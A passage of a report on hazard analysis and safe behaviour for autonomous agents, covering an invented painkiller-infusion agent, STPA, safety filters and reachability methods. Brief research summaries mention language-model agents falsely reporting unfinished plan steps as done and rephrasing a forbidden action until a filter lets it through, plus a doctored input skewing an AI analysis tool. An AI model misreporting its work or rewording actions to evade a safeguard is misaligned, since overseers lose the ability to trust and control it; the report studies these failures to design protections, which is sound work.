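# How autonomous agents represent hazards, act with caution and defer to humans

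## What does it mean for an agent to manage hazards?

An autonomous agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without waiting for a person to approve each step. A thermostat is a very simple example. Driverless taxis, drug pumps that set their own rate and language models that run commands on a company's live servers are also agents, but one wrong action by any of these three can kill someone or destroy something irreplaceable. Managing hazards means keeping such agents out of situations where that can happen, and giving them something sensible to do when they end up in one anyway or cannot tell whether they have.

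Fiction writers took up the problem before researchers did. Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", published in March 1942, set out three laws for imaginary robots. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces that law to a story from 1941. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) called on computer scientists to define "harm" formally enough for a planning program to check. In the same decade, the cognitive scientist John Fox set up a project on trustworthy autonomous agents for medicine. He looks back on the project and on *Safe and Sound*, his 2000 book with Subrata Das, in *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

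### The basic terms

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, written π(s) = a, where s is the situation as the agent observes it and a is the action. A thermostat's entire policy might be to switch the heating on below 19 degrees, switch it off above 21, and leave it alone in between. A driverless taxi's policy has the same form, but no engineer wrote it out case by case. Much of it is encoded in the numerical weights of neural networks, and nobody can tell what the car will do at a given junction just by reading those weights.

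*Harm* is injury, death, or serious damage to property, data or the environment. Examples include a scalded hand and a wiped customer database. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, gives a similar definition that covers people, property and the environment. This report adds data because agents can work on computers.

A *hazard* is a state or condition that can lead to harm if nothing stops it. If a pan of hot oil is on a stove with its handle sticking out over the edge, there is a hazard even if nobody ever gets hurt. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, calls a hazard necessary but not sufficient for an accident, and gives the example of a pavement delivery robot that is going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. ISO/IEC use the word more widely, for any potential source of harm, so the oil itself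 would count. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, prefers a narrower definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, under which a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are at their worst. The narrower definition is more useful for agents, because a kitchen robot can turn the pan's handle round but can't make hot oil harmless.

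*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. ISO/IEC point out that the likelihood itself has parts. With the pan, it depends on how often a child is in the kitchen, how often somebody knocks the handle, and whether an adult is close enough to pull the child away. To decide which hazards to deal with first, engineers commonly multiply likelihood by severity, often using only rough classes such as "unlikely" and "severe". But few people would regard a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths as the same problem as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death, even though both come to 0.001 expected deaths.

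No agent can reduce risk to zero, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends on the values of society at the time, and it changes a good deal. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), at the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person who flew every day could expect to do so for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Aviation exists because the Wright brothers accepted a far higher risk.

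An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo with an acceptable amount of time, money and effort. A photograph dragged to a computer's wastebasket can be restored, but emptying the wastebasket is irreversible if there is no other copy. Felling an oak is irreversible if the eighty years needed to grow a replacement is too long to wait.

A *safe state* is a condition the agent can enter and hold with low risk, such as a lift stopped at the nearest floor with its doors open. For road vehicles, engineers call it a minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, says a car must aim for a safe stop at the roadside if its human does not take over when required. If a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, the car must aim to stop at least within its lane. A car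 stopped in a live traffic lane is still in danger, but that is the least bad condition it can reach. Some agents, such as an aircraft at 10,000 metres, have nothing even that safe nearby.

Finally, an agent's *operating domain* is the set of conditions its builders designed it for. A robot lawnmower's might be dry grass, gentle slopes and no small children nearby. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that draft United Nations rules on automated driving would require manufacturers to document the domain, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. Evidence that an agent is safe inside its domain is very weak evidence that it is safe outside, so the agent also needs some way to recognise when it has left.

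### An invented example: the painkiller infusion

A hypothetical hospital agent manages a patient's pain relief in the days after an operation by controlling a pump that feeds an opioid painkiller into a vein. Every few minutes the agent reads the patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen level and the pain score the patient last gave, then raises the dose, holds it, lowers it, stops the pump or calls a nurse. Too much of the drug suppresses breathing and can kill the patient, while too little leaves the patient in pain.

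In this case, the harm to fear most is brain damage or death from lack of oxygen. The hazard is slow, shallow breathing while the drug is still being infused. The patient may well recover from this state if someone acts. The operating domain might be adults on a ward with a working monitor who are taking no other sedatives and have no history of breathing trouble during sleep.

The agent can only partly reverse an increase in dose. It can lower the dose at any moment, but it cannot remove the drug already in the blood, which may go on depressing the patient's breathing for some time after the pump stops. An antidote exists, but only the nurse can give it. "Stop" is therefore a poor safe state by itself. "Stop and call a nurse" is better, though it leaves the patient in some pain and assumes that a nurse comes. "Hold" is not a reliable safe state either, because the pump keeps running, and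 Asimov's clause about harm through inaction applies here.

Dobbe lists what any controller needs to keep a process safe: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The infusion agent can change the dose, but its observations are patchy because a sleeping patient gives no pain score and a sensor can slip off a finger. Its model must include the delay between a change of dose and the full effect, or it will keep raising the dose before the last increase has begun to work.

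Ordinary trial-and-error learning is a bad way to get a policy for this job. In reinforcement learning, as the National Academies describe it, an agent acts, receives rewards or punishments, and adjusts its policy to collect the largest total reward over time. That works for a board game, where losing does no harm, but on the ward the agent would find out that a dose is too high by giving it to someone. Rare dangers are especially hard to learn this way. If a certain dose stops the breathing of one patient in a thousand, the agent would have to give it to about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen once, and until then its experience would count in favour of the dose. Because rewards are added together, many comfortable nights can also outweigh one death unless somebody has set the penalty for a death high enough. Even then, as Dobbe observes of reward functions generally,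 the training only makes the dangerous outcome less probable. Training on simulated patients would avoid deaths during training, but any differences between the simulated patients and real ones could lead to errors in the policy.

### Safety and reliability

An agent can always do what its builders specified and still be unsafe. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) treats the belief that reliable systems are safe as the first mistaken assumption behind traditional safety engineering. *Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety depends on whether harm occurs. A chemical plant that consistently makes its product while leaking poison into the river is reliable but unsafe.

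Leveson's clearest case is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended towards Mars, it unfolded its landing legs, and the movement produced spurious signals. This was normal and the engineers expected it, but the programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed. The software therefore shut off the descent engines, as it was supposed to do on landing, and the craft fell to the surface. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. The fault was in how they worked together, so testing either part alone would not have revealed it.

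The infusion agent could fail in the same way. Suppose its builders gave it only a blood-oxygen reading and a rule that it may raise the dose for a patient in pain as long as the reading stays above 92%. A nurse correctly gives the patient extra oxygen through a mask, which can keep the reading high well after the patient's breathing has begun to fail. The agent can then keep raising the dose until the patient stops breathing, even though the sensor is accurate, the pump delivers what the agent orders, and the agent follows its rule exactly.

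Something similar happened in May 2016, when a Tesla Model S running Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the driver, Joshua Brown. Dobbe quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path, and could not do so. The investigators also faulted a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Neither finding was about a broken part. The car industry now has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

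A system can also be unreliable but safe. A pump that fails twice a day is a nuisance, but not much of a danger if it stops and sounds an alarm each time. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that releases gas in time is safer.

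A specification that permits a patient to suffocate is a bad one, and a reliable agent with a complete specification would be safe. Knowing this helps very little, because completing the specification is the hard part, and machine-learned components often have no meaningful specification to complete. The textbook's advice is to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and ask what happens when it is wrong. Accuracy matters, but a high accuracy figure can make an agent seem safer than it is. The infusion agent makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, so even if it is right 99.9% of the time, it makes a wrong decision about every three and a half days for each patient. Whether that decision causes an hour of discomfort or a death depends on the rest of the system.

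### Before use and during use

Designers build much of the rest of the system before the agent treats any patients. They search for hazards, set the operating domain, and decide which actions the agent may take. ISO/IEC rank the measures designers can use. The best is to remove the hazard by design, for instance by giving the pump a cartridge that holds too little drug to kill an adult. Guards and protective devices come next, such as a maximum flow rate that the agent cannot raise. They rank below safe design because they can fail or people can get around them. Instructions to users come last, because people may not follow them.

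No method of analysis guarantees that designers will find every hazard, and they can reduce but not eliminate many of the hazards they do find. For example, making a cartridge too small to kill anybody may also make it too small to last the night. The agent has to handle the remaining hazards while it runs. It can notice a hazard, avoid it, block it, or ask a human about it.

Noticing means working out from the observations that a hazard is present or approaching. A breathing rate that drops from 14 to 11 to 9 breaths a minute over half an hour is a warning, although any one of those readings alone might not raise concern. The policy handles avoiding, by lowering the dose at 11 breaths a minute, before there is much danger. A *safety filter* handles blocking. It checks each action the policy proposes and stops or changes the dangerous ones. If the policy proposes a higher dose at 9 breaths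 a minute, the filter blocks it. Because the filter is there for when the policy is wrong, it is most useful when it does not share the policy's mistakes. If both rely on the same slipped sensor, the filter will allow the same dangerous dose.

To ask, or *defer*, is to hand the decision to a human before acting. Suppose the patient is breathing 10 times a minute and reports a pain score of 9 out of 10. Raising the dose might stop the breathing, and lowering it would cause needless pain if the slow rate is normal for this patient. The agent cannot tell from its readings whether the rate is normal. The nurse can look at the patient, wake them, ask a question, and give the antidote if needed. But calling the nurse takes them away from another patient, and the agent still has to choose a rate for the pump while it waits for an answer.

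## How are an agent's hazards found before it is put to work?

Before engineers put an agent to work, they search systematically for its hazards and their possible causes, a process called *hazard analysis*. The older methods start with parts that break, which suits pumps, sensors and alarms. But an agent can also cause harm while every part works, and engineers need a different starting point to find those hazards.

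### Starting with what can break

A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted event and works down to its causes. For the infusion agent, the top event might be "the patient's breathing fails and no alarm sounds". The analyst joins the causes of an event with an OR if any one of them would be enough to produce it, and with an AND if they must all happen together.

Suppose that on any given night the breathing sensor fails with probability 0.02 and the backup alarm with probability 0.01. The patient is unprotected only if both fail, so the tree joins the two failures with an AND. If they are independent, the probability is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one night in 5,000. Suppose also that both devices are plugged into the same power strip, which fails with probability 0.001. That failure is enough by itself to leave the patient unprotected, so it enters the tree through an OR, and the total rises to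 about 0.0012, six times as high. Moving one device off the power strip would lower the risk far more than buying a sensor that fails half as often, which would only bring the total down to 0.0011.

Machine-learned parts can share causes of failure that are harder to see than a shared power strip. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) includes a fault tree for a self-driving factory vehicle that hits someone, and poor training data appears in two separate places in the tree. If two neural networks were both trained on too few examples of people in dark clothing, they may well fail to detect the same person.

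In *failure-mode analysis*, the analyst works in the opposite direction, listing the parts, asking how each could fail and tracing what would follow. Chambers scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. A vision system that misreads its surroundings gets 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, while an attack on the sensors gets 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, so the misreading ranks higher even though the attack would be slightly more severe. The scores are judgements, and a small change in one can reorder the list. Hospitals use this analysis too. In *Applying healthcare failure mode and effect analysis to enhance patient-controlled analgesia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to redesign how staff manage painkiller pumps.

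In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object that both methods assume that accidents begin with failures and that failures happen randomly enough to have a probability. These assumptions fit a worn valve fairly well but not software, because a program with a wrong rule applies it every time the relevant situation comes up.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is *STPA* (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Its users treat safety as a control problem and ask which commands could put the system into a dangerous state, even when nothing has broken.

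The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people involved are not willing to accept, so it includes harm as this report defines it but can also be a failed mission or a leaked secret. For the infusion agent, the losses are death or brain damage from lack of oxygen, and hours of severe pain. One hazard is that the drug is flowing into a patient who is not breathing enough. Another is that a patient is in severe pain and nobody who could help knows. A failed oxygen sensor is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas advise listing at most about seven to ten hazards, and never using the word "unsafe" to describe them, since the list is meant to define "unsafe". Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the drug must not flow into a patient who is not breathing enough".

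In the second step, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The agent sends commands to the pump, and the pump acts on the patient. The agent receives the patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen and pain scores. The nurse can overrule the agent, and can also give the patient oxygen, other medicines or the antidote directly. The diagram makes it easy to spot a missing arrow from the nurse's treatments back to the agent.

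The third step is to go through every command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways, shown here for the infusion agent:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | It does not stop the pump when breathing falls to 7 breaths a minute |
| The agent gives it in the wrong situation | It raises the dose for a patient who is in pain but already breathing slowly |
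| The timing or order is wrong | It raises the dose twice in five minutes, before the first increase has taken full effect |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | It pauses the infusion but restarts it before breathing has recovered |

Each entry has to include the situation that makes the command unsafe. Raising the dose is safe in some situations, or nobody would have given the agent that command. The analyst then turns each entry into a requirement, such as a minimum wait between increases, and can leave the number of minutes blank until someone has worked it out.

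The fourth step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain what could cause each unsafe command or keep a safe command from having its effect. For instance, the agent may correctly call the nurse, but the nurse may be busy with an emergency elsewhere. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the Mars Polar Lander accident as a loss scenario in which a false signal made the computer's model of the situation wrong, which led to the unsafe command.

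### A hazard with no broken part

The earlier example, in which an oxygen mask hid a patient's failing breathing from the infusion agent, follows the same pattern. Giving the agent a breathing-rate reading as well would not always help. Suppose the nurse also gives the patient a routine evening medicine that is mildly sedating. By two in the morning the patient is taking 12 breaths a minute, a normal rate, but the breaths are very shallow. The last pain score was 8 out of 10, so the agent raises the dose, and the patient may die.

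*Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* (Fazio and Firestone, 2020) describes a death that involved several of these factors. A 69-year-old man was recovering from spinal surgery with a pump that gave him an opioid when he pressed a button. He had also taken his usual gabapentin, which increases the risk of slowed breathing. Staff gave him extra oxygen when his blood oxygen read 88%. He was awake at 2:45 in the morning and unresponsive at 4:05, and tests the next day confirmed brain death. Fazio and Firestone report no fault in the pump, and staff had checked him at the prescribed intervals. They recommend continuous monitoring of exhaled carbon dioxide for every patient on extra oxygen, because it can reveal failing breathing before blood oxygen drops. In STPA terms, this monitoring adds feedback that was missing.

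A failure-mode table has no obvious row for this scenario, since nothing in it failed. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say that in every comparison so far it has found all the causes that the older methods did, and many more. For the details, they refer readers to workshop presentations. The fault tree is still useful to the hospital, because STPA does not estimate how often the power strip will fail.

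ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic faults, assumes that a car is safe when its systems do what their designers intended. That assumption can be false even when no part is broken, so a separate standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), covers those hazards. For example, a camera system may have no faults and still be unable to recognise what is in front of it, a problem that ISO notes is particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard calls such a weakness a *functional insufficiency*, and the circumstances that expose it a *triggering condition*. The infusion agent's functional insufficiency is its reliance on breathing rate and blood oxygen, and the triggering condition is a shallow-breathing patient in a mask.

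Harm may require several triggers at once. ISO describes a motorway assistance system that steers wrongly in one condition, and a driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect inattention in another. Worn lane markings might cause the first problem and sunglasses the second, but a crash happens only if the driver is also looking away. Engineers can respond by modifying the system, restricting where it operates, or having it hand over control. They must also test for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, which is much harder to do convincingly. ISO began studying a working draft of a new edition in July 2026. ISO's draft *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* would apply the same idea to diggers and bulldozers.

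Once safety engineers have found a scenario, they decide what to do about it using the *hierarchy of controls* described earlier, in which removing a hazard by design is better than guarding against it, and a guard is better than an instruction. Fazio and Firestone's list of good practice for painkiller pumps has measures at each level. If the hospital stocks each opioid in only one strength, nobody can load the wrong strength. A maximum dose programmed into the pump is a guard. A second nurse who checks the settings is a weaker protection, because both nurses can be tired. After the man's death, his hospital introduced standard order forms, guidelines and staff education. These are sensible, but most of them are near the bottom of the ranking.

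### Agents built on language models

Language models, like other learned components, come without a full specification. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) propose treating language-model agents the way safety engineers treat people. When a nurse gives the wrong drug, a hospital can blame and retrain the nurse, or it can accept that nurses will make mistakes and change the labels, storage and checks. They argue that most work on AI safety resembles retraining the nurse, and they want more attention to the system around the model.

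They look for a counterpart in AI agents to each of twelve well-known causes of human error. Fatigue corresponds to a task that needs more text than the model can keep track of, so the model loses track of a safety instruction given at the start. Pressure corresponds to false reports of success, such as when an agent may carry out only steps one and five of a plan but report all five as done. They suggest protections such as passing bulky subtasks to separate agents and making the main agent issue its commands in a restricted language that another program can check.

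Bellay and colleagues proposed these protections but did not test them. They also acknowledge that the comparison with people does not always hold. Slightly rewording a patient's chart can change what a language model does, though it is unlikely to affect a nurse. An agent may also reject a forbidden action, then keep generating the same action in other words until one version gets through.

Engineers now use language models for hazard analysis too, mainly because checking every command for four types of unsafe action is tedious. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and then applied STPA to the tool itself. An ordinary program creates a blank for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill in each blank or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one unnoticed. The analysis found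 hazards in the tool, such as a report released with unresolved errors or a doctored system description that influences the results. From these hazards the team derived eight rules for running the tool, which accompany 21 rules for writing the analysis.

The team then asked language models to analyse the tool, and counted how many of the rules appeared in their analyses. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight of the running rules and 18 of the 21 writing rules. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker pair, covered three of the running rules and 12 of the writing rules. The prompt already contained the rules and the team counted them with a keyword search, which makes these results less impressive. In an early run, the models covered more of the eight running rules as the prompt grew stricter, but the effect disappeared when the team repeated the test under controlled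 settings. Over three runs, the weaker pair averaged 4.7 of the eight with no rules in the prompt and 3.0 with all of them.

A more useful result came from 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, for example by inviting the model to invent a safety standard. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 1.03 without rules to 1.85 with the 21 writing rules. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Results also varied widely by model. Across a braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many of the extra entries were useful. Until they do, an engineer can reasonably use such a tool to find more candidate unsafe actions, but not to decide that the list is complete.

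### When there is no fixed list of functions

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that analysts can predict the hazards of a system with a specific job from the job and the place where it works. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider everything anyone might ask of it, anywhere. An infusion agent has five commands and one kind of patient, while a general office assistant at the same hospital might both answer letters and edit drug records.

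One reply is to give the agent a narrower job. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice system doesn't need to query its language model about making chemical weapons, so its builders should make such queries impossible, which removes a whole class of hazards. For the hazards that remain, they suggest asking what an incompetent or malicious person could do in the agent's position. That question would have helped Microsoft with Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users. Within a day, users had it posting racist messages. Narrowing the job works, but the builders give up the generality that made the model attractive.

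Analysts can also list the agent's actions instead of its tasks. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, do this for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. Its possible tasks are too many to list, but its three tools only let it list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues that the treatment is the reason.

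Each of those steps was an ordinary use of a permitted tool, so a rule about single actions would not catch the problem. Doshi and colleagues therefore write rules about sequences of actions and about where information may go. A program outside the agent would automatically block some of these sequences and flows, require others, allow others, and ask the user about the rest. For instance, private details may not go into an email, and the agent must message every attendee after each change to an event. In a formal model of the system, a search of all action sequences up to a set length found leaks only when the rules were absent. The guarantee depends on somebody having correctly labelled the private information.

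It also depends on the tools being narrow. "Send an email" has a limited range of effects, but "run a command on this server" is a single entry in the list of actions that covers everything the server can do. With a tool like that, listing the agent's actions is not much easier than listing its tasks, unless the builders first replace the tool with narrower ones.

Because any such list may be incomplete, Bloomfield and Rushby also want layers of protection that do not depend on the AI being right, preferably simple ones that engineers can verify by conventional means. A safety filter is one such layer. Chambers gives the example of a factory vehicle whose navigation error would cause a collision about once in ten years. Software that detects odd behaviour misses one error in ten, a remote operator misses one in ten, a separate laser-based system misses one in a hundred, and an emergency stop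 button fails one time in ten. Multiplying these rates together gives about one collision in a million years, a tenth of the target rate of one in 100,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and Chambers warns that they may not. The detection software may have been trained on much the same data as the navigation software, so it could miss the errors it is meant to catch. The remote override and the stop button both need an alert human. If the detector adds nothing and one operator's inattention makes both human layers fail, the estimate becomes one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the rate the target allows.

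## How can an agent represent a hazard?

Hazard analysis gives designers constraints written for people, such as "the drug must not flow into a patient who is not breathing enough". To obey that constraint, the infusion agent needs a version it can check against its readings and its next action. Designers can write it as a logical statement, a set of states to avoid, a pattern learned from examples, or a plain sentence for a language model to read.

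### Logic

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni called for a formal definition of harm and offered a first attempt. Their agent is a planner that stores the world as a list of facts, such as "paper.tex is a file", and each action as the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Weld and Etzioni add two kinds of instruction about harm, *dont-disturb* and *restore*.

A dont-disturb instruction forbids the agent to make a given statement false. In their example, a user asks a software agent to free some disk space, having earlier given it this rule:

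dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The sign ∨ means "or", and f stands for anything. The agent must therefore never make the statement "f is on a backup tape, or f is still a file" false. It may delete a file only if the file has a backup.

A dont-disturb rule requires that if a statement is true of something at the start, it must still be true of that thing after every step of the plan. This is weaker than requiring the statement to be true at all times. Weld and Etzioni chose the weaker rule because rules of the stronger kind can contradict each other, and no program can always tell whether they do. An agent that only has to avoid new violations can always obey every rule at once, if necessary by doing nothing. But it has no duty to correct an existing violation. If a patient is already breathing too slowly when the infusion agent starts planning, a dont-disturb rule against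 slow breathing does not require the agent to stop the pump.

The planner builds its plan one action at a time. Before adding an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each rule to work out when the effect would break the rule. Deleting paper.tex has the effect "paper.tex is no longer a file", which breaks the rule if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then tries four repairs. First, if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and can stay, but here the file still exists. Second, if the effect occurs only in some circumstances, the planner can make sure those circumstances do not arise, but deleting a file always removes it. Third, the planner can satisfy the rule's other condition by copying the file to tape first. Fourth, if that is impossible too, it drops the action and looks for another way to free the space. If there is no other way,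 the agent refuses the user's request.

A restore instruction is more lenient than dont-disturb, because the statement only has to be true again when the plan ends. An agent with the rule restore(compressed(f)) can decompress old mail to search it, as long as it compresses the mail again afterwards. In Weld and Etzioni's ranking, dont-disturb overrides the user's request, which overrides restore. Restore therefore suits reversible changes, and dont-disturb suits irreversible ones.

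The scheme assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has one predictable result. These assumptions are reasonable for a disk that nothing else is modifying, but not for a hospital ward. The scheme's statements are also either true or false, so the agent can't express that a higher dose makes breathing failure slightly more likely. The next section covers methods that account for how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prevent harm that other people were about to cause, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying and worried that the agent might neglect useful work to keep checking for dangers.

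John Fox and Subrata Das designed their agents to make decisions with incomplete or contradictory information, as doctors often must. The *domino* model in their book *Safe and Sound* is a loop that runs from beliefs to goals, possible solutions, commitments, plans and actions, and then back to beliefs. If a patient's pain score is 8, the infusion agent forms the belief that the patient is in severe pain, and then the goal of relieving it. The agent lists possible solutions, such as raising the dose or calling the nurse, and collects arguments for and against each. It commits to the option best supported by the arguments, turns it into a plan, carries out the plan, and updates its beliefs from the result. It can also weigh arguments about beliefs, such as whether a patient is breathing slowly because of sleep or the drug.

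An agent can represent a hazard as an argument against an action, without putting a number on the risk. For example, "The patient took a sedative at eight o'clock" is an argument against a higher dose even if nobody knows how much the sedative raises the risk. *The CREDO stack*, Fox's short history of this work, describes software that also links each argument to its evidence so that a doctor can check it.

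Safety rules can enter this loop at different points. An obligation, such as "if breathing is slow, get a nurse to the bed", applies at the beginning, where it turns a belief into a goal. A prohibition can count as an argument against an option, but enough arguments for the option may outweigh it. For a hazard that can kill, it is safer to write the prohibition as a condition that must be met before the action can start. PROforma, the programming language that grew out of the model, allows such conditions on every task and also lets a plan include conditions for abandoning it, such as a breathing rate below 8.

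Doctors, including general practitioners in New Zealand, have used PROforma software widely. In one trial, its recommendations for breast cancer patients followed best practice significantly more often than the decisions the specialist team made alone. Fox reports that every trial up to then had shown measurable benefits. These systems advised clinicians, so the trials are evidence of how good the advice was, not of how well agents act alone. People also had to write all the rules and supply the facts.

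### Sets of unsafe states

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary lorry, with no room to steer round it. The brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 225 / 10 = 22.5 metres. If the system takes half a second to react, the car covers another 7.5 metres first, so it needs 30 metres. Now suppose the car is 25 metres from the lorry and the system has not yet begun to react. The car has not hit anything and all its parts are working, but it will hit the lorry at about 7 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can.

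The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has happened, which for the car are those where the gap is zero. The *unsafe set* also includes every state from which the agent can no longer avoid the failure set. For this car, a state is unsafe if the gap is smaller than 0.5v + v²/10, where v is the speed. Doubling the speed to 30 metres per second raises the distance needed from 30 metres to 105. The agent stores this boundary and checks whether its next action would take it across.

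The infusion agent has a similar boundary. The drug already in the patient's body is like the car's speed, because it keeps acting after the pump stops. The time the nurse takes to arrive is like the delay before the brakes work. If the drug will stop the patient's breathing in eight minutes and the nurse needs ten to arrive, the patient is already in the unsafe set, even if their breathing rate is still normal.

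*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a general method for finding such boundaries. An engineer supplies a model f(s, a), which gives the next state after action a in state s, and a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the harm has happened. For the car, the margin is the gap to the lorry. The method then computes a value V for every state, using an equation that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give in this form:

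V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

The "max" selects the action with the safest future, and the "min" takes the smallest margin from the present onward. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the agent will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. When the car is 40 metres from the lorry and travelling at 15 metres per second, V is 10, because the car can stop 10 metres short. At 25 metres and the same speed, V is −5, because the car would need 5 more metres of road. The unsafe set is every state where V is negative.

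Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with the margin as a first guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The first pass finds the states that are one step from an unavoidable crash, the next finds those that are two steps away, and so on. The safest action in any state is the one that leads to the highest V. A safety filter can leave the policy in control while V is well above zero and switch to the safest action when V gets close to zero. The section on safety filters covers barrier functions, a related way of keeping an agent inside a boundary.

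The boundary is accurate only if the model is. On ice, where the same car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 120 metres to stop, and an agent using the dry-road boundary would brake far too late. The computation also grows very quickly with the number of quantities in the model. A table with 100 values each for gap and speed has 10,000 entries, but one with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion. Somebody also has to write the margin as a formula, which is easy for a gap in metres, but nobody has a good formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling.

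### Hazards learned from examples

Nakamura and colleagues replaced the formula with examples. Their system first learns a *world model*. One part of it compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a *latent state*, and the other predicts the next latent state after a given action. People label images as safe or failed, and a small neural network learns to predict the label from the latent state. This network replaces the margin ℓ, and the world model replaces f. The latent state contains far too many numbers for a table, so another neural network learns an approximation of V by trial and error inside the world model, which avoids real spills during training.

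The first test of the method was a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem simple enough for a computer to solve almost exactly. The learned version received only small images and the car's heading. It classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.987 for a version given the car's exact position. From 250 starting states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle, the learned version avoided it 240 times and the other version 246 times.

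In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been useless. In one recorded accident, the learned V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the failure detector reacted only at step 28, when they were lying on the table. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced how often a red block fell, from 36% of trials to 20%, and raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%. A rival method, which blocks actions whose estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold, did worse. With a strict threshold, it still let a block fall in 22% of trials and left the task unfinished in another 70%.

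The team then used a real robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. To test the filter, the team trained a dangerous policy on demonstrations of a person lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 trials with or without it.

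The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed on bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. With one of these bags, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the system recognised the new bags as similar objects but could not predict how they would move. Missing data can also make the filter too cautious. When the researchers removed all right turns from the simulated car's training data, the filter classed a state as unsafe if turning right was the only safe action.

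Reachability offers a formal guarantee only when the model is exact, and this version has none because any of its learned parts can be wrong. It also needs examples of failure, since it can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. Spilling sweets 150 times to get those examples does little harm, but a hospital cannot collect 150 overdoses in the same way.

### Hazards in plain language

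In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely solved that problem. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put the robot's rules, which they call a *constitution*, at the top of the model's prompt.

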